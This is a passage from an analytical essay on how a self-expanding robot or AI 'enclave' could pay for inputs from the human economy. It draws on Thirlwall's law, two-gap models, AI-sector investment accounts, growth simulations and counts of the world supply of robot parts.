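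Low prices caused large losses for producers. The International Energy Agency found that more than 90 percent of major Chinese solar manufacturers were losing money, according to pv magazine's *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026). Their combined loss grew from about $4.4 billion in 2024 to almost $5.5 billion in 2025. *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿* (魏, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, covers the 22 listed companies that make the panels and their main ingredients. In the first nine months of 2026, 19 of them lost money, and the 22 together lost 31.4 billion yuan (about $4.7 billion).

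A company can keep buying inputs for a time while it is losing money. JA Solar lost 3.64 billion yuan over those nine months, yet its operations brought in 3.98 billion yuan more cash than they used (陆, 2026, *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元*). But its debts had reached 80 percent of its assets, so it had little room to borrow for new plants. An enclave in this position could keep its machines supplied for a while after it could no longer pay for growth.

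At first, input prices fell faster than solar module prices, because the makers of polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar cells, had overbuilt even more than the module makers. Polysilicon prices fell by over 70 percent in 2023 and another 40 percent in 2024, so by the end of 2024 the revenue from one module bought about twice as much polysilicon as two years before. During 2025, however, module prices were stable at under nine cents per watt while polysilicon prices rose by nearly 30 percent, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar Market Faces Pressure; Long-Term Growth Intact*. The revenue from one module then bought almost a quarter less polysilicon. Cheap inputs can thus soften a collapse in selling prices, but only while suppliers also have too much capacity.

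The manufacturers have tried to hold back output, as a single owner would. Hammer's *54 Prozent weniger Zubau* cites a Citi Research assessment that joint efforts to limit production and price wars are having an effect, and the International Energy Agency reports module prices 10 to 30 percent above their 2025 level. Polysilicon stocks still reached a record 600,000 tonnes in August 2026, enough for more than six months of world wafer production.

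Newer models have also helped somewhat. Jinko Holdings (2026) sold its Tiger Neo 3.0 modules for about one cent per watt more than conventional ones in the third quarter of 2026, and its gross margin rose from 7.3 to 12.3 percent in a year, though it still made a net loss. But a better panel competes with the old one for the same rooftops, and rivals soon release their own. Companies selling something other than panels did much better. Across all 99 listed solar companies in the Yicai count, including makers of inverters, films and production equipment, profits of 36.1 billion yuan almost offset losses of 37.1 billion. Krugman's solution seems to work for products that meet a different need, and much less well for improved versions of a product already in surplus.

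## How the enclave pays, in theory and in today's accounts

A manufacturer whose sales no longer cover its purchases can keep buying only while someone else makes up the difference. A country that imports more than it exports is in the same position. Trade and development economists have worked out how fast such a country can grow, and their formulas apply to the enclave with small changes.

### Thirlwall's law

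Anthony Thirlwall, an economist at the University of Kent, reasoned that a country's imports cannot outgrow its exports for long unless it can finance an ever-growing deficit. Thirlwall (1979), in *The balance of payments constraint as an explanation of international growth rate*, assumed that the relative prices of exports and imports stay the same. Exports then grow at a rate x, which depends on incomes abroad. Imports grow at π × y, where y is the growth rate of national income and π is the percentage by which imports rise when income rises by one percent. If exports and imports must grow together, then

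y = x ÷ π.

Britain's exports grew by 4.1 percent a year between 1951 and 1973, and its π was 1.51. Dividing the first number by the second, as the formula does, gives growth of 2.7 percent a year, which matches Britain's actual growth. Germany's exports grew by 10.8 percent a year and its π was 1.89, which gives 5.7 percent, also the actual figure. Across eleven rich countries, the rankings by predicted and actual growth had a correlation of 0.89.

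Japan was the main exception. The formula allowed growth of 12.5 percent a year, but Japan grew by 9.5 percent and built up a large trade surplus. Thirlwall presumed that its factories and workforce could not grow any faster. A country can grow more slowly than its trade allows, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

If a robot factory buys twenty gearboxes for every robot it makes, its imports rise in proportion to its output. Its π is therefore 1, and it can grow only as fast as its exports. If its engineers improve the design so that 1 percent more output takes only 0.5 percent more imports, π falls to 0.5 and the factory can grow twice as fast as its exports. When prices change, x must be the growth of import capacity.

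### The two-gap model

Hollis Chenery and Alan Strout published the best-known version of the two-gap model in 1966 to work out how much foreign aid poor countries needed. Such a country must save part of its income to invest, and it must also earn foreign currency, because it cannot make some of the machines itself. Savings cannot replace the missing currency. In the simplified form that Thirlwall (2011), in *Balance of payments constrained growth models*, gives,

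growth rate = the smaller of (s × p) and (i × q).

Here s is the share of income saved, and p is the extra output from each unit of investment. i is the share of income spent on imported investment goods, and q is the extra output that goes with each unit of those imports. If savings would allow growth of 4 percent but foreign currency only 3 percent, the country grows by 3 percent and some of its savings go unused. The Soviet Union and Japan ran short of foreign currency for machinery while they were industrializing.

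### The enclave's budget

The enclave has the same two limits. Its robots can build only so many new robots, and it can pay for only so many bought-in inputs. Every year,

sales revenue + outside finance = running inputs + imported equipment.

Running inputs keep the existing plant producing. They include gearboxes for this year's robots, electricity and repairs. Imported equipment is whatever the enclave must buy to expand, such as machine tools and transformers. If the equipment bill is proportional to the capacity added, then

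growth rate = (sales revenue + outside finance − running inputs) ÷ cost of the imported equipment needed to double capacity.

Suppose the factory's hundred robots build a hundred more each year. The gearboxes for the new robots cost $1 million, as before, and electricity and repairs cost another $400,000. Each robot the factory keeps also requires $10,000 of bought-in machine tools and power equipment, so doubling capacity requires $1 million of this equipment. Each robot sells for $30,000.

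| Outside finance | Robots sold | Sales revenue | Running inputs | Imported equipment | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60 | $1.8m | $1.4m | $0.4m | 40% |
| $0.8m | 40 | $1.2m | $1.4m | $0.6m | 60% |
| $2.4m | 0 | none | $1.4m | $1.0m | 100% |

In the bottom row, outsiders pay for everything and the factory keeps every robot it builds. More money would not make it grow faster, because its robots are already producing as much as they can.

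To keep growing at 60 percent a year, the factory needs 60 percent more outside money each year, which can be sustainable. If it borrows $8,000 a year per working robot at 10 percent interest, and borrows more to pay the interest, its debt levels off at $16,000 per working robot, about half the price of a robot, because the number of robots grows faster than the interest accumulates. If growth fell below 10 percent and the factory kept borrowing at the same rate per robot, debt per robot would rise without limit.

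Thirlwall finds that outside money makes little difference to long-run growth. In his example, exports pay for 90 percent of imports and grow by 10 percent a year, and imports grow twice as fast as income (π = 2). If the deficit stays a constant share of income, the country can grow by 4.7 percent a year, slightly less than the 5 percent it could manage with balanced trade. The rate is lower because the borrowed part of the import budget grows only as fast as income, while exports grow faster.

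This result depends on the deficit growing no faster than income. For some years outside money can grow much faster than that, and then

growth of the import budget = θ × growth of sales revenue + (1 − θ) × growth of outside finance,

where θ is the share of the import bill that sales cover. Suppose sales cover 40 percent of the bill and grow by 50 percent in a year, while outside finance grows by 150 percent. The import budget then grows by 110 percent. If outside finance stayed level instead, the budget would grow by 20 percent, and if investors withdrew completely, it would shrink by 40 percent. An enclave that relies heavily on investors can therefore grow much faster than its sales, but it could also come to a sudden stop.

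### Objections to the payments limit

Krugman, who explained Japan's export success by its widening range of products, thought Thirlwall had reversed cause and effect. He dismissed the payments limit "a priori", finding it implausible that payments problems could hold back growth for decades, especially in an economy that traded as little as the United States did in the 1950s and 1960s. He thought countries' growth rates differ mainly because their productivity grows at different rates, and he saw no way for a trade deficit to slow productivity growth.

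In 1979 Thirlwall suggested how a payments deficit could worsen itself. The government has to restrain demand, so factories run below capacity and companies invest less. Technology then improves more slowly and the country's goods become less attractive, which increases the deficit. In 2011 he called Krugman's direction of causation implausible in turn. He also cited a study of ten rich countries by Alonso and Garcimartín, in which trade imbalances led to changes in income but not in relative prices. This is evidence against the idea that prices correct trade imbalances, but it does not rule out Krugman's explanation, in which relative prices also stay roughly constant.

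Another objection is that the law may be little more than arithmetic. If π is the growth of imports divided by the growth of income, and exports and imports grow at the same rate, then x ÷ π must equal y. McCombie (2011), in *Criticisms and defences of the balance-of-payments constrained growth model*, recalls raising this point in 1981. He answers that economists estimate π from equations that also include relative prices, which could have turned out to do most of the adjusting but didn't. According to Blecker's *The debate over ‘Thirlwall’s law’*, critics still charge that most tests have only checked whether exports and imports grow at similar rates in the long run. McCombie has since used simulations to defend the law again in *Why Thirlwall's Law Is Not a Tautology*.

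Neither objection weakens the enclave's budget much, because the budget is presented as an accounting identity. The enclave has to pay its suppliers whether exports drive growth or growth drives exports. Krugman's argument does cast doubt on the assumption that export growth is determined outside the enclave, since a productive enclave might find new things to sell.

McGregor and Swales raised a different problem in the 1980s. They argued that a small country can sell as much as it likes at the world price, so foreign demand cannot limit its growth. McCombie replies that measured demand responds much too weakly to price for this to be true of real countries. But the claim seems close to true for a young enclave with a small share of the robot market.

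*The Ghost of Financing Gap* (1999), by William Easterly, then at the World Bank, tested the version of the two-gap model that aid agencies used to calculate how much money a country needed. This version predicts that aid raises investment at least one for one, and that investment raises growth in a fixed proportion. The first prediction held in only six of 88 countries, and both held only in Tunisia.

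Thirlwall defends the two-gap model by pointing to the many poor countries that are desperate for foreign currency. This answers the complaint that domestic goods could replace imports, but it doesn't answer Easterly's finding that aid often wasn't invested in machines, and that investment in machines often didn't lead to growth. Money lent to an enclave is more likely to be spent on machines, because the lender can pay the machine-tool maker directly, whereas a government that receives aid for machines can spend the money it would have used for them on salaries. But the enclave could easily buy machine tools without increasing its output, for example if the factory is still waiting for a transformer.

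### The AI sector as an island

Today's AI sector buys equipment from human-run industry and sells services back, as an enclave of robots would. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) imagine all of America's data centers and AI labs on an island that trades with the human economy. The island's "AI GDP" is the value of what it produces minus the inputs it buys from outside.

Korinek and McKelvey start their estimate from the electricity that AI data centers use. They convert it into hours of chip time using data on which chips the centers contain and how much power each type draws. Multiplying the hours by rental prices gives $219 billion of computing in 2025, up from $37 billion in 2023. Based on anecdotal reports, they assume that half of the computing goes to training and research and half to inference, which means running finished models for users.

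| Billions of dollars, rounded | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services revenue | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Power | −5.9 | −11.9 |
| Data-center labour | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| AI services labour | −4.5 | −11.0 |
| AI GDP | 102.5 | 250.7 |

Only the services sold to humans pay for imports, because training adds to the island's own stock of models. Korinek and McKelvey call these services "imports" in one passage but treat them as exports in their later account, which is the only reading that fits the table.

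The services figure is also an estimate rather than observed revenue. Korinek and McKelvey set it at 1.5 times spending on inference compute, based on data about AI companies' profit margins. Because they infer output from compute spending, the figure includes answers to people who pay nothing. That is reasonable for measuring production, but it makes $164 billion a generous estimate of the cash available to pay suppliers.

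### Falling prices for AI services

Korinek and McKelvey also estimate that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance fell by about 97 percent a year per token, the fragment of a word that AI companies use as their unit of billing. Answers became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a comparable answer fell by 94 percent a year. A dollar therefore bought roughly sixteen times as many comparable answers as a year earlier.

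They compare this to Bhagwati's immiserizing growth, because the island sells far more but its prices collapse. The island's terms of trade did worsen, but its import capacity did not shrink. Modelled services revenue rose by 142 percent in 2025, much faster than the price of chips or electricity could plausibly have risen. Prices also fell largely because better algorithms and chips reduced the computing needed for each answer. Similarly, a robot factory would not be in trouble if it cut its prices because it needed fewer gearboxes.

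The figures cannot show how strongly buyers respond to lower prices, because the estimate calculates revenue as a fixed multiple of computing. Estimated revenue would have risen by 142 percent even if customers had not spent more in total. Performance is measured by benchmark scores, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between these scores and economic value is uncertain. They expect the price decline to slow or even reverse once buyers compare AI with the cost of human labour instead of with last year's AI.

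### What AI GDP leaves out

The island's biggest purchases do not affect its GDP. When it buys a $30,000 chip, investment and imports both rise by $30,000 and cancel out. The same happens with data-center buildings. AI GDP can therefore more than double in a year while the island's sales fall far short of what it pays its suppliers.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects the missing purchases from company filings. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $226 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is $755 billion. Combining these figures with the island accounts gives a rough trade balance. The 2026 balance rests on the assumption that services revenue and running costs grow at their 2025 rates.

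| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Services sold | 164 | 398 |
| Power and labour | −23 | −51 |
| Equipment and buildings | −381 | −755 |
| Balance | −240 | −408 |
| Balance without $155bn a year of ordinary investment | −85 | −253 |

The bottom row excludes investment equal to the five companies' total in 2022, before the boom. Some of that money went to warehouses, offices and older cloud services, but some already went to AI, so the true deficit probably lies between the figures in the two rows.

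The sources also differ in other ways. The companies report their worldwide spending, while the services estimate covers only the United States. Microsoft's 2025 figure covers the year to June, before much of the latest increase. The five-company total leaves out xAI and four smaller data-center owners, which spent about $38 billion in 2025. The island accounts also have no separate line for AI researchers' pay.

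*Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026), a paper by staff of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that the national accounts do not yet have product categories for AI alone. US trade data also combine AI chips with other chips, so they cannot show how much of the enclave's equipment is imported.

Even so, the deficit is large on either measure. In 2025, sales covered about 40 percent of the island's import bill if the bill includes all capital spending, and about two-thirds if it excludes ordinary investment.

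### Who pays for the deficit

Much of the money probably comes from the five companies' other businesses. Profits from advertising at Meta and Alphabet, and from retail at Amazon, can help pay for chips. In the island accounts, this money counts as outside finance even though it never leaves the company. A robot enclave owned by such a company would have the same support, while an independent one would have to persuade investors to fund it.

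Lenders and landlords also provide funding. Oracle set up a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026 to pay for its next round of construction. A lease lets a company use a building or machines that someone else paid for, in return for years of payments. Microsoft's commitments to leases that had not yet begun rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. Some of Oracle's customers pay in advance or bring their own chips, and those chips do not appear in Oracle's capital spending.

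These backers expect the sector to earn the money back. Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive the AI sector must have become to justify the investment. They take the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022 as the annual cost of replacing worn-out equipment. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, the sector started with 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of capital. Spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, including their own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. Part of this replaces old equipment, so

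growth factor of capital = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7.

In the model, companies want capital in proportion to the sector's productivity. So if managers are not wasting money, they must believe this productivity has risen about 2.7 times.

Under the same assumptions, each dollar of capital must bring in 40 cents a year, 15 cents for the return after inflation that Wachter and Wachter require and 25 cents to cover wear. The enlarged stock of about $1,670 billion must therefore earn roughly $670 billion a year, about $420 billion more than the old stock needed to. For comparison, the island's services brought in about $141 billion in 2025 after paying for power and labour, even with free use counted as revenue.

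The investment shows what managers expect, and they could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter recall the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s, when companies built far more than customers turned out to need. Each company may also be counting on customers that the others expect to win. When Wachter and Wachter calculate the required rise in productivity for each company separately, it ranges from 2.0 times at Amazon to 6.1 times at Oracle. They also give reasons companies might invest too little, including managers' dislike of risk.

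If productivity doesn't jump again, annual investment in their model eventually settles at about $441 billion, 60 percent below their estimate for 2027. A chip or transformer maker that had built new plants for the peak would lose many of its orders. Suppliers who think this could happen have good reason to expand slowly, even when their order books are full.

Outside finance also cannot keep doubling for long. The five companies' spending equaled about 7 percent of all US private fixed investment in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is about 14 percent. Three more doublings would bring it to $6 trillion a year, more than all US private fixed investment today. Investors worldwide could supply some of that, but an enclave whose equipment bill doubled every year would have to pay most of it from sales within a few years.

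## Simulations of an automated sector fed by the existing economy

Outside money matters most at the beginning, when an enclave has almost nothing to sell. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* presents Binder's model of an autonomous sector that investors supply every year, which gives a rough idea of how much an enclave could grow with that money.

### The seed model

Let K be the sector's capital, Y the yearly output of the existing economy (which stays constant), s the share of Y that investors hand over, and g the rate at which the sector's capital can reproduce itself. Then

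yearly increase in K = gK + sY,

and a sector that starts from nothing has

K = (sY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

after t years. If it takes k dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, the sector's output matches the existing economy's when K = kY. Solving for the time gives

T = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + gk ÷ s).

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates a growth rate g of 0.61 a year for US production methods if labour costs nothing. With g = 0.6, which means doubling every 14 months, and k rounded to 3, the formula gives 4.5 years if investors invest 13 percent of GDP and 12.5 years if they invest 0.1 percent. Binder reports about five and about twelve years for these two cases.

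He treats 13 percent as a rough upper bound because that is what the United States invests in structures, equipment and housing. Most of the rest of the economy makes consumer goods and services, which the sector couldn't use. Reaching the bound would require all the new and replacement buildings and machines that American investors now pay for.

Giving the robot sector a much smaller share of investment delays its growth only a little, because most of that growth comes from repeated doubling. The forecast 2026 spending of the five big AI investors equals about 14 percent of US private fixed investment, or roughly 2.5 percent of GDP. A robot sector that received that much every year would match today's economy after about seven years.

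### If the sector must keep buying parts

These times assume that the sector can make everything it needs once it receives its first machines. An enclave can't, and the same equations show when this limitation starts to matter.

The sector's total investment in year t is sY × e^(gt), of which investors supply sY. Their share is therefore e^(−gt), which falls to a half after 14 months, a third after 1.8 years and a tenth after 3.8 years, whatever the value of s. If bought-in parts make up a tenth of the value of every new machine, investors' contributions can cover those parts for 3.8 years. After that, a sector that sells nothing can invest no more than ten times what investors contribute, so its capital grows by the same amount each year instead of doubling.

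| Share of GDP handed over | Years to match today's economy, nothing bought in | One-tenth bought in | One-third bought in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| 2.5% | 7.2 | 14 | 41 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | about 300 | about 1,000 |

The robot factory with its twenty gearboxes belongs in the last column, since a third of each robot's value is bought in.

Such a sector would have many robots it couldn't use and would sell them. If these sales didn't change any prices, they would pay for the missing parts, and every row would return to its first figure. The twelve-year result therefore depends on the sector either making everything itself or keeping the same terms of trade while it grows as large as the whole economy. The second is hard to believe. Only the 13 percent case largely avoids this problem, and only if the bought-in share is small.

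### Seventy-one industries

Binder's main model drops the separate sector and follows the US economy as 71 industries. It uses input-output tables, government accounts of what each industry buys from every other. Each industry starts with its present capacity. A planner then decides at every moment how much of that capacity to use and how much more to build, subject to the rule that

output of each good ≥ amount used up by industry + replacement of worn-out capital + consumption + new capital.

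Consumption stays at today's level. The planner steers towards the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. According to the turnpike theorem, that is the best route to almost any distant goal, much as a driver on a long trip detours to the motorway.

The American economy is far from that mix. In the 398-industry version from the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery would have to rise from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of output, primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent.

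Industries grow at different speeds, so the economy has no single doubling date. Binder uses the utilities industry, mainly electricity, as the best stand-in for the economy as a whole.

| Output of utilities | Labour free, plants used as now | Labour replaced at a cost, plants used as now | Labour replaced at a cost, plants running around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
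| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

In the middle column, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. By then the economy's mix of industries is close to the fastest-growing one, which would double about every 1.3 years. Utilities grow slowly because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Machinery and metals double within months because they are small compared with what the planner can devote to them. With plants running around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million around year four, which Binder finds broadly comparable to a separate count of component supplies.

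Paying for robots and computing instead of getting labour free adds only 0.2 years to the first doubling, while using existing plants more intensively saves 1.9 years. Like idle gearbox capacity for an enclave, the extra operating hours yield more machines before anyone builds a new plant.

The country's other assets help much less. The United States has roughly $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, and Binder let the planner tear some of it down and reuse the components. This saved at most a few months, even when the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of their value. Most of the stock is already in use, and houses are of little use for building factories. Davidson and Hadshar's point that early growth can come from redirecting existing factories still holds, but it applies to factories that already make the right kinds of goods.

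### Delays and saving

In these runs, a new plant starts producing as soon as the planner pays for it. Binder then adds a delay between investment and production, and separately limits the share of GDP the planner can invest. The table gives the results with plants running around the clock.

| Share of GDP invested | Electricity doubles: no delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
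| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

A half-year delay costs 1.5 to 1.7 years because it recurs at every step. The machine-tool plant opens late, so the turbine plant gets its tools late, and the power station gets its turbines later still. In an economy with only one good, the growth rate x with a delay of L years satisfies

x × e^(xL) = g.

At Binder's around-the-clock rate of 0.71, output doubles about every year with no delay, every 1.5 years with a one-year delay, and every two years with a two-year delay.

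Binder thinks an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic. Most factories take one or two years to build today, but the fastest large ones take about six months, robots would work through the night, and installing equipment takes less time than constructing buildings. Giving each industry its own delay changes the result little. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* does this and gets a maximum growth rate of 0.68 a year, against 0.63 with one delay for structures and another for equipment.

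These are fixed construction times, though. A buyer who orders a grinding machine from a maker with a full order book must also wait until the maker has filled earlier orders, and that wait gets longer as orders grow. The model has no queue because the planner never orders more than the makers can deliver.

Investing more than about 70 percent of GDP doesn't speed up growth any further, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Even 30 percent is well above the 18 percent of GDP that the United States now puts into private investment. In the simulation with no limit on investment and no growth in consumption, the invested share passes 60 percent by the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth. Binder acknowledges that no real economy would hold consumption down for that long.

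### How suppliers behave in the model

An enclave depends on the machinery makers above all, and the model has them doubling their output within months. Several assumptions make this possible.

Automation is complete from the start. Robots staff the gearbox plant, the foundry that casts its housings and the mine that supplies the foundry, so none of them needs to hire workers. During the enclave phase, people still run these places, and a gearbox maker that wants to add a night shift must hire and train workers for it. The 4.3 years, like Binder's annual doubling, therefore start after the enclave phase ends. Binder notes that the transition may also start slowly, until investors redirect their money and builders learn automated construction. He also expects the economy to have shifted a good deal towards capital goods by the time full automation arrives, which would shorten the transition.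 That is reasonable, but the shift would have to happen during the enclave phase, at whatever speed human-run suppliers can manage.

The model holds net exports at their present level, and American capacity supplies everything beyond today's production. This is too strict for an enclave, which could also buy bearings from Japan and Germany. It is also too lenient, because it ignores whether anyone in the country knows how to make a particular product. If the United States imports nearly all of some special bearing, the model still lets the domestic machinery industry supply the extra ones, using that industry's average inputs.

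The same averaging can hide a scarce product inside a broad industry. Suppose gearboxes are 2 percent of machinery output, and gearbox plants can expand by only 5 percent a year. The table counts a dollar of gearboxes and a dollar of pumps alike as a dollar of machinery, so when machinery output doubles in the table, gearbox output doubles too. But a factory that needs twenty gearboxes per robot could build only 5 percent more robots a year.

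A finer table wouldn't reveal the problem, because the tables record what industries bought from one another in an ordinary year and contain no information on how fast any seller could have expanded. Binder's table of 398 industries, in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives a maximum growth rate of 0.56 a year, slightly more than the 0.53 he gets from 71 industries.

When Binder raises the cost of robots and computing tenfold, the growth rate falls only from 0.56 to 0.33. This is good evidence that the cost of replacing workers won't be the deciding factor in the sector's growth. But the test provides little evidence about scarcity, because although each robot uses ten times as many inputs, the economy can still produce more of all of them. Which products can't be expanded in time is an empirical question, and the disputed cases are chips and falling ore grades.

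The model also uses a planner instead of a market. The planner knows that demand for machine tools will last and builds the plants at once, while a real manufacturer can't be sure that demand will last long enough to repay a loan. The planner also doesn't pay anyone, so the early rise in goods prices that Binder expects comes from his reasoning about markets, not from the simulation. He thinks this rise would restart idle factories and might draw more people into factory work. The rise is consistent with what Lewis's model implies for suppliers past their turning point.

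When Vasco Grilo shared an interview with Binder (Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, 2026) on a discussion forum in September 2026, he commented that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

That seems right about the simulation, which searches for the fastest path the accounts allow. Binder would reply that the path is slow in one respect, because every industry keeps using today's methods, and that competition between firms and countries would push them to reinvest. Both points concern a fully automated economy, so they give no reason to expect a human-run gearbox maker to expand sooner.

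### More output from human-run factories

AI could help that gearbox maker before robots can replace its staff. Davidson and Hadshar build their tenfold estimate for AI-directed human labour from three rough factors:

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times |
| More manual workers | about 2 times |
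| Together | about 10 times |

The first factor is based on studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker. The second is based on a similar comparison between firms, in which the top firms are about three times as productive as the average. The third assumes that many office workers move to manual jobs once AI does their old work. Multiplying the three factors gives 12, which is rounded to 10.

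This would let an enclave buy more before prices rise. In the earlier gearbox example, the enclave reached its turning point after 4.7 years. If the makers could produce ten times as many gearboxes, the turning point would come after 10.2 years, or after 8.0 years if other customers also wanted ten times as many. The delay is limited because the increase in capacity happens once, while the enclave's orders keep doubling.

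Tenfold looks too high for gearboxes, however, because better workers still need grinding machines. By Binder's figures, running every American plant 168 hours a week with no downtime would raise his maximum growth rate from 0.61 to 1.38 a year. This roughly implies that the same equipment could produce at most a little over twice as much. AI direction might add to that by cutting scrap and speeding up each job, but some of the gap between top firms and average ones is probably due to better equipment, and better direction alone wouldn't close that part.

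If gearbox output only doubled, the turning point would move from 4.7 years to 7.2, or to 5.7 if other customers also doubled their purchases. To achieve the rest of the tenfold gain, gearbox makers would need more grinding machines, which the enclave would also be trying to buy.

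## Counts of when robot production would use up world output

The earlier examples used an invented figure for the gearbox industry's sales, 100,000 units a year. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated the real industry's output in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI. They studied how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that people still run the factories, so their figures describe what the conventional economy could do before robots build robots.

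### Robots and parts in 2025

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The doubling time for humanoids is an unreliable guide to future output, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. If the trend continued to 2031, factories would make about 75 million humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière consider this projection much more speculative than the same one for other types of robot.

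They then divide world output of each part by the number in one robot, which gives a ceiling on how many robots can be built a year. One such part is the reducer, a precision gearbox between a motor and a joint that trades the motor's speed for the torque needed to lift a leg. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and their humanoid has six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads in joints like the hip, cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and compact strain wave reducers fit into wrists. The ceilings imply 22 reducers per humanoid, close to the twenty gearboxes in the running example.

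| Part | Humanoids a year, if they got the whole supply | Doublings from 2025 output |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 5.0 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 5.0 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 6.0 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 6.3 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1,250,000 | 6.3 |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a push | 1,500,000 | 6.6 |
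| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7.9 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 8.2 |

The top and bottom of this table are only about three doublings apart. An enclave that learned to make its own reducers would soon run short of torque sensors and encoders, and then of roller screws. Other parts are much more plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, so robot output could grow a hundredfold without straining those industries.

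The real ceilings are lower, because other products need the same parts. A quadruped takes four planetary reducers, so at these rates the humanoids and quadrupeds of 2025 already used about 14 percent of world output. Industrial robot arms also need reducers, and their makers will keep buying them as humanoid production grows.

The count also depends on the robot's design. Denain and Rivière chose a low- to mid-range humanoid with simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think such designs could raise the number of reducers per robot threefold or more. But warehouse work and light manufacturing may not need such hands, and better software has already let robots with plain grippers do precise work.

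### The absorption date

The absorption date is when the enclave's demand for an input reaches the amount it can get. If demand and supply both grow steadily, then

years to absorption = ln(obtainable supply ÷ present demand) ÷ (growth rate of demand − growth rate of supply).

Both growth rates are continuous (ln(2) divided by the doubling time), but counting in doublings is easier. The reducer ceiling is 31 times 2025 humanoid output, or about five doublings above it. Suppose humanoid output doubles every six months and reducer output every two years. Demand for reducers then grows by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 more doublings a year than supply and catches up after 5 ÷ 1.5 = 3.3 years. If humanoid output doubles once a year, the pace Davidson and Hadshar expect from robots that build robots, the difference is only half a doubling a year and demand takes about ten years to catch up.

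In the fast case, humanoid makers use up the supply in about 2028, when they are building 1.6 million robots a year. In the slow case, they use it up in about 2035, at 16 million a year. The robot industry is much larger at that point when it grows more slowly, because suppliers have more time to expand.

The two-year doubling comes from Denain and Rivière's baseline, in which reducer output doubles by 2028 and quadruples by 2030. They consider this a reasonable minimum, consistent with the makers' current plans. The next table keeps that rate and changes the other assumptions.

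| Reducers available to humanoid makers | Humanoids double every 6 months | Humanoids double every year |
|---|---|---|
| All of world output | 3.3 years | 9.9 years |
| Half of world output | 2.6 years | 7.9 years |
| All, but each robot needs three times as many | 2.3 years | 6.8 years |
| A hundred times world output | 7.7 years | 23 years |

If supply grew a hundredfold and then stayed fixed, it would allow fewer than seven further doublings of robot production, since 100 is less than 2⁷. At the present pace, those doublings would take 3.3 years. Errors in the counts matter little for the same reason. Denain and Rivière think their figures for parts such as sensors and servo motors are probably too low, since there is little public data. If the true supply of some part is twice the estimate, robot production in the fast case would absorb it eight months later.

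Errors in the growth rates matter far more, especially when supply grows almost as fast as demand. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could plausibly reach 10 to 30 times its present level by 2030 if a surge in demand made reducers very profitable. If output has already doubled when the surge begins at the end of 2027, it would have to grow another five- to fifteenfold in three years, or by 71 to 147 percent a year. At the upper end, reducer supply would grow faster than an enclave that doubled every year, and there would be no absorption date for reducers while that lasted.

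Denain and Rivière argue that reducers are much easier to make than chips. Reducers have tolerances in micrometres instead of nanometres and need no clean rooms, and Chinese makers are already expanding aggressively at low margins. These are good reasons to expect growth above the baseline, but they don't establish a thirtyfold increase, which would also require many more gear-cutting and gear-grinding machines.

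### How many robots by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the parts ceilings with factory construction times, which range from about half a year in China to more than two years in most Western countries. Much of 2028 would therefore go into building factories. The table gives the yearly rates they think the world could reach by the end of 2030, three years after the surge begins.

| Type | Clearly or probably achievable | Plausible with aggressive expansion | Difficult |
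|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

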